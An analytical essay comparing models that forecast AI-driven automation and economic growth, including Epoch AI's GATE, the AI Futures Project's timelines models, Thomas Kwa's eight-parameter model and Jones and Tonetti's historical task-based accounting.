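*GATE* combines human and digital work across all tasks using a CES function with ρ = −0.65, or an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Output depends on this combined labour and on ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. In one setting, workers move freely from automated tasks to the rest, and in the other they can never leave the task they started with. With unlimited AI, and before capital has time to adjust, output is about 40% higher with free movement than without it when AI does 40% of tasks, and 4.5 times as high when AI does 90%. *GATE* offers no intermediate case, because the planner would then have to choose workers' moves and AI investment together.

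In the model, an imaginary social planner decides how much to spend on consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and hardware and software research. It also divides computing power between training and running AI. The planner maximises the value of present and future consumption, and by default it knows exactly how automation will unfold. Although building chips quickly is very expensive and about 30% of the chip stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, the planner still builds a great many. Once AI can do every task, training has no more value and the planner stops it.

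### Investment that nobody is making

When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the simulations, most tasks became automatable within two decades, and economic growth rose to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings, growth exceeds 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when it does between 50% and 70%. The simulated world economy grows by 23% in 2027, a result they call extremely unlikely.

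Growth at a given automation share depends on how quickly automation advances. Going from 20% to 30% automation raises output by about 25%, assuming GATE's elasticity, unlimited AI, free movement of workers and a fixed stock of ordinary capital. The economy therefore grows by about 25% if this takes one year, but automation adds only about 2.2% a year if it takes ten. The claim that growth exceeds 20% at 30% automation holds only if investment advances automation as quickly as it does in the simulation.

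Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's optimal investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, whereas actual spending on AI computing is $200 billion a year in the default inputs. The planner spends so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years is worth a huge sum.

Potlogea and Ho tried three changes that might make the results more realistic. The first weakens the returns to research, as if developers could capture only part of its benefits. The second makes investors face a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. The third prevents workers from changing tasks. With all three, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI does 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak. Growth still passes 30% a year around full automation. The first two changes together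 cut initial AI investment from 24% of output to about 15%, though weaker returns to research alone hardly change it.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI, and that economists' confidence in ruling out explosive growth is hard to justify. But they cannot identify the main reason why the model's planner invests so much more than the real world does. They suggest regulation, taxes on AI profits, doubts about robotics and conformism, and they allow that investors may see something that the model gets wrong. Investment is GATE's one large prediction that anyone could check immediately, and it was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. The model is more useful for showing that bottleneck tasks need not prevent fast growth once AI labour becomes abundant than for estimating when that might happen.

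Epoch AI similarly says in the documentation that the outputs depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts. Its *Epoch impact report 2025* (2025) adds that realistic predictions would require calibrating the model with real-world data.

*GATE* lists limitations that could bias its results in different directions. The model leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. It also leaves out the need for data, which could delay automation, especially of physical work. It assumes that software can do every human task without extra equipment, so it could do plumbing without a robot. Firms do not compete, and regulation does not reserve any tasks for people. The list of tasks never changes, and a single elasticity describes how all of them combine at every stage of automation.

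One limit on effective compute is that some training steps must happen in sequence, so adding more chips eventually stops helping. Research cited in *GATE* suggests that this could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Better algorithms and longer running times would then have to make up more than five orders of magnitude to reach the default requirement for full automation.

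### The same models with newer inputs

The Full Takeoff Model originally had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. By 2025, measured growth was about twelvefold a year. The model's best-guess inputs put full automation at about 2040, and entering the faster growth moves that date to late 2034.

An update in 2025 also lowered the requirement for AGI. It assumed that the AI systems of late 2024, with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. If going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, full automation would need about 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶. This change alone moves the date to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. Other scenarios with different growth rates and gaps gave dates from the end of 2026 to the mid-2030s. The earliest of those dates has almost passed without full automation.

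The 2.5% was a guess, but the result is not very sensitive to it. Starting from 1% instead raises the requirement only to about 5 × 10³². The assumed distance from 1% to 100% matters much more. Widening it to eight orders of magnitude raises the requirement to about 10³⁵. The update therefore still depends on a guess, now about the shape of the curve rather than the total computation needed for AGI, and it starts near the bottom of the curve, which is poorly supported.

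Faster growth also weakens the effect of partial automation on the end date. Twelvefold growth is about 1.1 OOMs a year before AI has contributed much. In the simple two-rate calculation, shortening takeoff by two years would delay AGI by three years only if growth during takeoff reached 2.7 OOMs a year. In the updated model, AI barely changes the pace of progress until it can do more than 80% of research tasks. Most of the progress towards that point comes from larger training runs and human research.

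GATE has had no comparable update. In December 2026 Epoch AI still listed 10^36.5 effective FLOP and a gap of 55% as the defaults. The FLOP requirement comes from Cotra's work, which assumed 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective FLOP relative to 2025 algorithms and does not appear to correct for the difference. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year between 2020 and 2025, the same requirement would be about 10^34 in GATE's units. Effective compute growing tenfold a year would reach it more than two years sooner.

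## Forecasts of automated AI research before and after their structure was changed

Changing only the inputs moved the Full Takeoff Model's best-guess date for full automation by more than ten years. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has changed both the structure and the inputs of its model. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, along with a model of how soon AI could do the coding. It replaced that model in December 2025. Less than two months later Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a much smaller model based on the replacement.

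All three models forecast nearly the same milestone, so comparing them is a rough test of how a model's structure affects its forecast. The test is rough because the inputs and the exact milestone also changed, and the developers corrected some mistakes.

### One speed-up between the present and a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the basis for the dates in *AI 2027*, forecasts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive. This is an AI that does coding tasks thirty times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many copies of the AI as it has research engineers.

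One of their two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons. In March 2025 the best AI could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and they estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, which is about sixteen doublings away, or six years at a constant pace. Jurkovic thought a month and a half of work would be enough, which is about ten doublings away, or a little under four years at the same pace.

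Both forecasters gave a chance of at least 40% that the doublings would speed up, with each taking 10% less time than the one before. A critic who examined the code pointed out that any number of such doublings fits into 45 months. The required horizon then matters much less. AI reaches a horizon of a month and a half after 29 months, and a horizon of ten working years, about eighty times as long, after 37 months.

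The other method starts from an AI that has mastered RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering tasks, and lists the abilities it would still lack. Lifland's median estimates included 18 months of progress to handle longer tasks, 3 to handle complex codebases and 6 to work without outside feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone to be strictly harder than the last, even though the abilities look separate. In the model, AI therefore always reaches the milestones in the same order, and the months are added together.

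Both methods estimate how many months of progress at the 2024 pace remain before the superhuman coder. AI shortens that time through a single *progress multiplier*, the factor by which it speeds up the improvement of algorithms. Lifland's median estimate of the multiplier when the superhuman coder arrives was 8.5. Algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and compute for the other half, so a multiplier of 8.5 would make overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

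The model has no tasks from which to calculate the multiplier along the way, so it interpolates. If m₀ is the multiplier now, m₁ the multiplier at the superhuman coder, and p the fraction of the distance covered, the intended formula was

multiplier = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^p

The code left out the subtraction and addition of 1, and calculated m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^p instead. With m₀ at 1.1 and m₁ at 8.5, the results are:

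| Distance covered | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| All | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The two formulas give the same values at both ends, where the forecasters chose them, and differ only in the period of partial automation. The bug made the median date about nine months earlier.

The multiplier made the forecast dates much earlier. With it, the model's dates for the superhuman coder were January 2027 if doublings speed up and September 2028 if they don't. Without it, Lifland's median inputs would give dates of around mid-2028 and mid-2031, allowing a few months to make the AI fast and cheap.

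### Coding tasks and research taste

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the December 2025 replacement, calculates AI's contribution from the work AI does. Its main milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI that can do all of a company's coding. Informally, a company with an automated coder would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder.

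In the simulation, effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do, along an S-shaped curve. The company divides its programmers and AI optimally among the tasks, and a CES function with σ = 1/3 combines the results. Extra programmers working in parallel bring diminishing returns, so four times as much coding labour speeds up coding only about twofold. The simulation then combines coding with the computing power available for experiments. Because the two are slight complements, research output stays limited even if coding is unlimited.

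Several factors limit the gains from partial automation. If AI can do unlimited work on half of the coding tasks, and programmers can move to the rest, coding labour rises 2.8-fold. Diminishing returns reduce the speedup to about 1.7-fold, and the shortage of computing power for experiments reduces it further. Early gains are smaller still because AI is only somewhat faster than a person when it first becomes able to do a task.

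The model treats research taste separately, as a multiplier on the value of each experiment. It gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and the best researcher in a thousand a taste of 3.7. AI's taste rises with effective compute, and AI takes over choosing experiments from every researcher whose taste is worse than its own.

This also delays the benefits. AI at the level of the median researcher improves only the choices of the weaker half of the staff, and raises the company's average taste by about 12%. AI at the level of the best researcher in a thousand raises the average to 3.4 times what it was without AI. At that point the AI is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which can do all AI research without people.

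From then on, taste largely determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. In the model, software efficiency (S), the algorithmic part of effective compute, grows at a rate proportional to

research effort × S^(−β)

where β again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If each doubling of S also raises taste by m doublings, research effort grows as S^m and the growth rate as S^(m−β). Progress then accelerates through taste alone if m is greater than β, with no extra computing power.

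With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling of AI's speedup of research takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the AI 2027 model.

Most of this change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The old model based the pace of this later stage on a single guess about how long people would need to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman AI researcher. The new model gives taste its own curve, so the developers could estimate its slope from how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills. Those skills may be poor guides to research taste, but forecasters can at least check how quickly AI improved at them.

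### Where the five years came from

With Lifland's median settings, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides this five-year shift as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
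| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The last row clearly reflects a change in structure, because the old model treated research as if it needed only labour. The second and third rows are changes to inputs that the developers could have made without rebuilding the model. About 0.6 years of the second row reflects new evidence that the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland's median settings predicted, so little of the five-year shift came from observing AI progress.

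The two years in the first row reflect a change of structure and two corrections, one to the interpolation bug and the other to a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model did not account for ideas becoming harder to find, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency grew twice as fast forever.

The sizes of these corrections are known only from the old model. Lifland and Jurkovic's document records that in May 2025 Lifland revised the model to allow for diminishing returns, which delayed the median by 13 months in the time-horizon method and by 8 months in the other. With several smaller changes, the medians moved from August 2027 to February 2029 and from December 2028 to March 2030, respectively. The bug changed the forecast by about nine months.

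These effects overlap, so subtracting them from the two-year delay would not isolate the effect of modelling tasks. But their size suggests that the corrections account for more than half of the delay. The rest comes from replacing the old interpolation, which even without the bug gave half-finished AI more influence on research than the task model does. Modelling tasks explicitly probably delayed the forecast date by less than a year, about as much as adding experiment compute did.

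The five-year figure also depends on which version of the old model is the starting point. If the time horizon grows at a steady rate in the old model, the shift is 3.25 years. Lifland's own forecast moved less than either figure. In April 2025 Lifland put the superhuman coder at 2030, later than both methods' estimates, partly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet.

### Kwa's eight parameters

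The new model has 33 parameters. Kwa's version, which METR published in February 2026, has eight and treats coding and research taste as one kind of work. It consists of two equations. Software efficiency grows at the rate

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

and the share of AI research that AI can do is

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work. L/(1−f) is the labour on each remaining task, as in Amdahl's law. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and to compute. Kwa combines the two in a Cobb-Douglas function, so increasing either one alone can raise research output without limit.

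The second equation is a logistic curve, the standard S-shape. The parameter v determines how steep it is, which is easier to see with the equation in another form:

f/(1−f) = (C × S/E)^v

The left side is 1 at 50% automation and 99 at 99% automation, so going from 50% to 99% takes 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa lets 1/v vary from 1.5 to 4.2.

| 1/v | From 50% to 90% | From 50% to 99% | From 50% to 99.9% |
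|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (steepest curve) | 27 times the effective compute | 985 times | 32,000 times |
| 2.85 (middle of the range) | 520 times | 490,000 times | 350 million times |
| 4.2 (flattest curve) | 10,000 times | 240 million times | 4 trillion times |

The range is very wide because the uncertain number, v, is an exponent. Near the top of the curve, effective compute must grow by 1/v orders of magnitude each time the share of work left to people falls tenfold.

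Fast growth makes the range much narrower when it is measured in years. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold a year, or thirteenfold combined. At that pace, a 985-fold increase takes 2.7 years and a 240-million-fold increase takes 7.5 years.

This gap is wider than the one in the Full Takeoff Model. On Kwa's curve, going from 20% to 99% takes 3.9 to 10.9 orders of magnitude, while Davidson's best guess for going from 20% to 100% was four. Kwa's curve covers only AI research, which one would expect to be less varied than all cognitive work, which Davidson was describing.

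To produce dates, Kwa assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026. Kwa also assumes that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, and that compute growth also slows after 2029. Random draws from the ranges give a median of late 2032 for 99% automation, although the note's more detailed results give mid-2032. Kwa calls the inputs basically educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date.

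In this model, even 99% automation makes research only between 1.6 and 5 times as fast if compute is held constant. It raises the labour on each remaining task a hundredfold, but α is between about 0.1 and 0.35. Most simulations still show research output 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, and Kwa finds that growing compute contributes more to this than growing labour.

### What changes if automation never reaches 100%

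Kwa's curve never reaches full automation. In the AI Futures Project's model, the S-curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, and the simulation treats anything above 100% as full automation. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary, but the curve has to level off somewhere above 100% for AI to ever do all the work.

The difference is small until late in the process. If the two curves have the same slope and midpoint, the project's curve reaches 100% at the effective compute where Kwa's is at about 95%. At that point, people in Kwa's model still do a twentieth of the work, and labour is about 21 times as productive as before AI.

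AI never reaches the automated coder milestone in Kwa's model. No task in the model can substitute for another, so a company that dismissed its last researchers would produce nothing, however small their share of the work. The forecaster therefore has to choose a level of automation, such as 99%, as the milestone instead. Going from 99% to 99.9% requires another 1.5 to 4.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

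Keeping people in the process also rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Near the top of the curve, 1/(1−f) grows as S^v. Research effort then grows as S^(αv), and the growth rate of software efficiency scales as S^(αv−β). In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the exponent αv−β is always negative. Automation therefore only partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress can speed up only if compute or the number of researchers grows fast enough.

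In the larger model, by contrast, people stop limiting research at a specific level of effective compute, and better research taste may then keep accelerating progress until it approaches physical constraints. Kwa therefore offers the small model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards. The missing last percent of automation hardly matters for the period up to 99%. By 2035, software in most of Kwa's simulations is at least a thousand times as efficient as in 2026.

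### Which guesses move the date

The most troublesome parameter in the larger model describes whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the last. According to METR, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, found a smaller but still large effect with settings from December 2025. When he replaced accelerating growth of the horizon with steady growth, the forecast moved five years later, to 2034. With steady growth and a faster doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030.

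Kwa removed the time horizon because it seemed too poorly defined to determine that number. In the small model, the slope of the automation curve and diminishing returns matter most. The median is still 2034 with β at 0.9, near the top of its range. The median reaches 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. The balance between labour and compute matters little because both are growing quickly.

Kwa concludes from this that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The small model is weak support for such a strong claim. Its dates are within a few years of the larger model's, which suggests that research taste and full automation are not essential to the forecast. But it takes some of its inputs from other forecasting models, and its fixed automation curve leaves out the possibility that the last tasks are much harder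 than the curve implies. Kwa's own view is less certain than the model's output.

Replacing the time horizon with v also moves the uncertainty rather than removing it. Both describe how gains on a scale of general capability turn into real work. The advantage of v is that repeated estimates of uplift could reveal it. In Kwa's model, the uplift to labour is 1/(1−f), so

uplift − 1 = (C × S/E)^v

and uplift minus one grows at a steady rate whenever effective compute does.

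If uplift was 1.25 at the start of 2025 and 1.6 a year later, uplift minus one grew 2.4-fold, from 0.25 to 0.6. At that pace it reaches 99, which corresponds to 99% automation, in late 2031. If uplift at the start of 2026 was instead 1.8, uplift minus one grew 3.2-fold and reaches 99 in early 2030. Both 1.6 and 1.8 are plausible, and the AI Futures Project's website gave 1.6 until its developers corrected it to 1.8. Two estimates a year apart are therefore not enough to date 99% automation to within a year. Kwa also could not test the model on earlier data, because AI did little research before 2025.

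### The 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, changed the inputs of the December model but not its structure. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reason was faster growth in METR's time horizons, including those of newly tested models. Kokotajlo reduced the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. In three months, new data and judgements had reversed much of the delay introduced by the December model.

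As of late November 2026, the project's latest revision is *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, dated August 16. In it, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead add two ways of estimating how much effective compute an automated coder requires. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue as a function of capability. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift.

In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals, as it does in Kwa's model when effective compute grows steadily. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. If current uplift were 1.04, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers plausible, it would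 arrive in spring 2030.

The full model gives an earlier date for the automated coder. With Kokotajlo's settings and the uplift method, its median is October 2027, with an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. A reader quoted these figures from the forecast page on the AI Futures Project's site. The date is probably earlier partly because the coding curve can pass 100%, so uplift doubles faster and faster as the last tasks approach automation.

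Kokotajlo's overall median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is November 2028. The exact month means little, because the same page listed the superhuman AI researcher, which should come earlier, one month later. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, lower than the model's 70% and nearly 90%. Lifland's median is still later than Kokotajlo's by about as much as before. All of these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it.

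The three methods of estimating the requirement gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo sees as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and, according to the update, may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also share the rest of the model, including its forecasts of compute, so an error there would affect all three dates.

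A reader raised a more basic objection to the uplift method, which is that AI may be unable to work without programmers however much it speeds them up. The project replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding, so uplift is a reasonable indicator of how close it is to doing all of it. Whether that is right depends on the shape of the automation curve near full automation. On Kwa's curve, an uplift of 20 means that people still do 5% of the work and nothing gets done without them. On a curve that passes 100%, a similar uplift can mean that the last tasks are about to be automated. The two curves are nearly the same until then, so forecasters can't use past uplift to choose between them.

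The August update also included a structural change whose effect the developers could isolate. Earlier versions assumed that a better algorithm improves AI immediately, although a company must first train a new model with that algorithm. Including the training time made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Coding and research taste both still depend on effective compute, although the update calls the idea that training compute is a single number determining capability "increasingly fraught". The project's website now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index instead. But the model calculates the index directly from effective compute, adding the same number of points for each tenfold increase, so it still contains only one measure of capability.

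According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research. Halstead takes this as a sign that human-level coding is also closer than expected. That follows if one quantity drives both abilities. If they advance separately, AI may become good at choosing experiments long before it can do all the coding, or the reverse, and progress in one would be little help in predicting when the other will arrive.

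## Historical data on automation and growth

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines and computers all took over tasks during that time, but none of them changed the growth rate for long. Growth might have slowed without automation, so the steady rate does not show that automation contributed little. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts this record but thinks it distinctly possible that AI will raise the growth rate.

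Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure that contribution in a draft paper. Its numbers keep changing, so the figures below come from the March 29, 2026 version unless otherwise dated.

### Better machines and better workers

Jones and Tonetti use official US statistics on output, productivity and incomes. The data cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software) from 1987 to 2017. They want to explain total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that additional workers and capital do not account for. It averaged 1.2% a year in private business.

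Their task model divides this growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Machine improvement and human improvement are the rates at which machines and humans get better at a given task. The baseline combines human improvement with everything unrelated to automation, such as better products. Capital's share of income appears because faster machine improvement helps only with the tasks machines do.

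Official statistics do not record how fast people improve at individual tasks, so Jones and Tonetti work it out indirectly. Output per worker, after an adjustment for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year in private business. Some of that growth came from automation, which left people with fewer tasks to concentrate on. In the model, this effect equals

automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

where the automation rate is the fraction of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. With a rate of 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the effect is about 2.4 percentage points. That leaves a baseline of −0.1% a year, and machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people to explain the rest. The gap was at least 3 points in every sector, from 3.2 in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

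The statistics count gains from education separately, which helps explain why they show people barely improving. Jones and Tonetti also suggest comparing how well a graduate today and one from 1950 would invert matrices or write essays without a computer. Today's graduate would probably not be much better.

For these figures, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks machines take over use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that remain. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, because the work that machines do well tends to take people a long time. If the assumption holds, the true gap is at least 3.6 points. But some work, such as nursing, uses a lot of labour because machines are bad at it. If machines mostly took over tasks that used less labour than average, the gap could be smaller.

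### Asking an AI what machines could do in 1957

Official statistics don't include the automation rate either. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to estimate it from the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list at least 100 tasks that were essential to a sector, already existed in 1950 and could in principle be done by people. They asked what percentage of each task machines did in 1957, 1967 and so on, and took a simple average across tasks.

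For private business, the estimated automation share is 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The 2023 figure is so high partly because the list leaves out work that did not exist in 1950.

The method is still rough. The instructions for motor vehicles tell ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times.

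The main finding depends heavily on these estimates. If the true automation rate were half the measured one, the minimum gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the gap in software would be negative. The choice of σ matters less. The gap is 2.2 points at σ = 0.1 and 6.2 points at σ = 0.5.

### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace but could do only the tasks they already did in 1950. Those tasks would have become very cheap, and with σ below 1, spending shifts away from tasks as they become cheaper. Capital's share of income would therefore have fallen to almost zero, whereas it rose to 42%. By the end, further improvement in machines would have added almost nothing to growth.

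If automation had been frozen, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Productivity grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023, or about 2.4-fold in total. With an 87% loss, it would have risen by only about 12%. By the same calculation, agriculture would have lost 28% of its growth. For the other industries, Jones and Tonetti freeze automation in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up. Motor vehicles would have lost 57% of their growth, retail trade and software 50%, and computers 20%.

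These percentages depend on counting all of a machine's later improvement as a benefit of automation, since switching a task to a machine adds nothing by itself. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have worked just as hard on machines that could not take over any new tasks, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge is doubtful.

The estimate has also changed. The January version attributed essentially all growth since 1950 to automation. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The general finding that growth depended on machines taking over more tasks is easier to believe than any of the percentages. The finding also implies that a capability score can be a poor guide to AI's economic effect if the score rises mainly because AI gets better at tasks it could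 already do.

### A hundred million times the computing power

Computers show how little growth can come from improving one kind of machine. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its users are not 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

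The share of private business income that goes to the owners of computers has stayed within a narrow range. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to about 3%. Businesses use far more computing power now than they did then, but its price has fallen so much that they spend a smaller share of income on it. When computing gets cheaper, a task model predicts that its share of income will fall if σ is below 1 and grow if σ is above 1.

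Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to software, which accounts for about 2% of US output. If everything software does today became free and unlimited, output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is software's share of output. The gain is 2% if σ is 0.5, which is the version Jones uses in talks. At the paper's own value of 0.3, it is less than 1%.

This calculation covers only what software already does. It omits new tasks that abundant software could take over, although the historical accounting suggests that new tasks were the main source of growth. It is therefore a good argument against expecting explosive growth from cheaper code alone, but it does not estimate the effects of AI that writes code.

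Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour and a third of output. They put the gain at 18%, but they hold the amount of every other task fixed, so the displaced office workers produce nothing. If all those workers moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the same CES function would give a gain of about 48%. Neither figure includes new machines that the economy would build or any effect on research.

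Weak links can also protect workers. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Jones's explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. Automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise wages, because the worker becomes the scarce part of the process.

### Two projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Research spending is a fixed share of output and produces ideas, which make machines better at every task they can do. Machines then take over more tasks in both production and research, so output rises, and research spending rises with it. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

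In the first projection, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines initially improve 3.6 points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

Jones and Tonetti run this projection under three alternative assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth explodes in the first case, falls towards 0.5% a year in the second, and climbs very slowly towards 19% in the third. The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so economists could not tell from growth statistics which assumption was correct until late this century.

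The second projection assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the historical rate, so the real economy is already behind it. If the economy began to behave this way now, the same path would lead to infinite income in the mid-2060s.

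Jones's slides from May 2026 contain newer projections. The slides don't give years for the growth rates, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, dates the highest rate to 2040.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in annual improvement | at least 5 points | at least 3 points | not given |
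| Growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | essentially all | 87% | not given |
| Extra income in 2060 if history continues | 19% | 13% | about 15% |
| Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers | no such projection | almost 10% | 13% |

The elasticity also seems to have changed. Bayesian Investor gives it as 0.2. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from the published version of Jones's essay (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026) that fits the same value. In that calculation, replacing cognitive labour worth half of all inputs raises output by 19%. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be about 35%.

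### Why the explosion waits for the last tasks

In the model, once capital's share of income is steady, income per person grows at a rate of

human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

This formula has no term for machines getting better at tasks they already do. Such improvement affects growth only by helping machines take over more of the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.3, growth of 10% a year requires machines to take over about 7% of people's remaining tasks every year, and growth of 30% requires about 21%. Income can become infinite only when the human share of tasks reaches zero.

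The automation rate rises as automation speeds up research. To find out whether it rises fast enough for an explosion, Jones and Tonetti calculate how much further growth each 1% of output growth eventually produces through new ideas. Growth keeps accelerating if the result is more than 1% and settles at a constant rate if it is less. They get 0.95% for the historical projection and 2.06% for the one based on computers.

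At 0.95%, the historical projection falls just short of explosive growth, whereas the January calibration led to it. The draft's long-run projection thus changed within ten weeks from accelerating growth to a constant growth rate, although its projections for the next few decades changed little.

In the full simulation, the explosion comes about 40 years after the start, later than the value of 2.06% might suggest, because machines have to work through the weak links first. A simplified, single-equation version of the model puts it at 23 years.

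Harm from AI could come sooner. Jones points out that breaking one link is enough to break a chain, so someone could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before robots can do physical work. Even if economic growth rises slowly, then, some of AI's effects could arrive quickly.

### Objections to the projections

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links and treats Jones and Tonetti's paper as a good illustration. Several objections concern how their model represents innovation.

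Researchers in the model cannot target bottlenecks. In reality, whatever holds back the rest of the economy is valuable, and Jones notes in his slides that weak links earn high returns. Firms should therefore put extra effort into automating them, as they do in Farboodi and colleagues' model. Jones and Tonetti can partly defend their approach because the historical automation rate comes from an economy in which firms already had that incentive. But their projections leave out any increase in that incentive as bottlenecks become more valuable.

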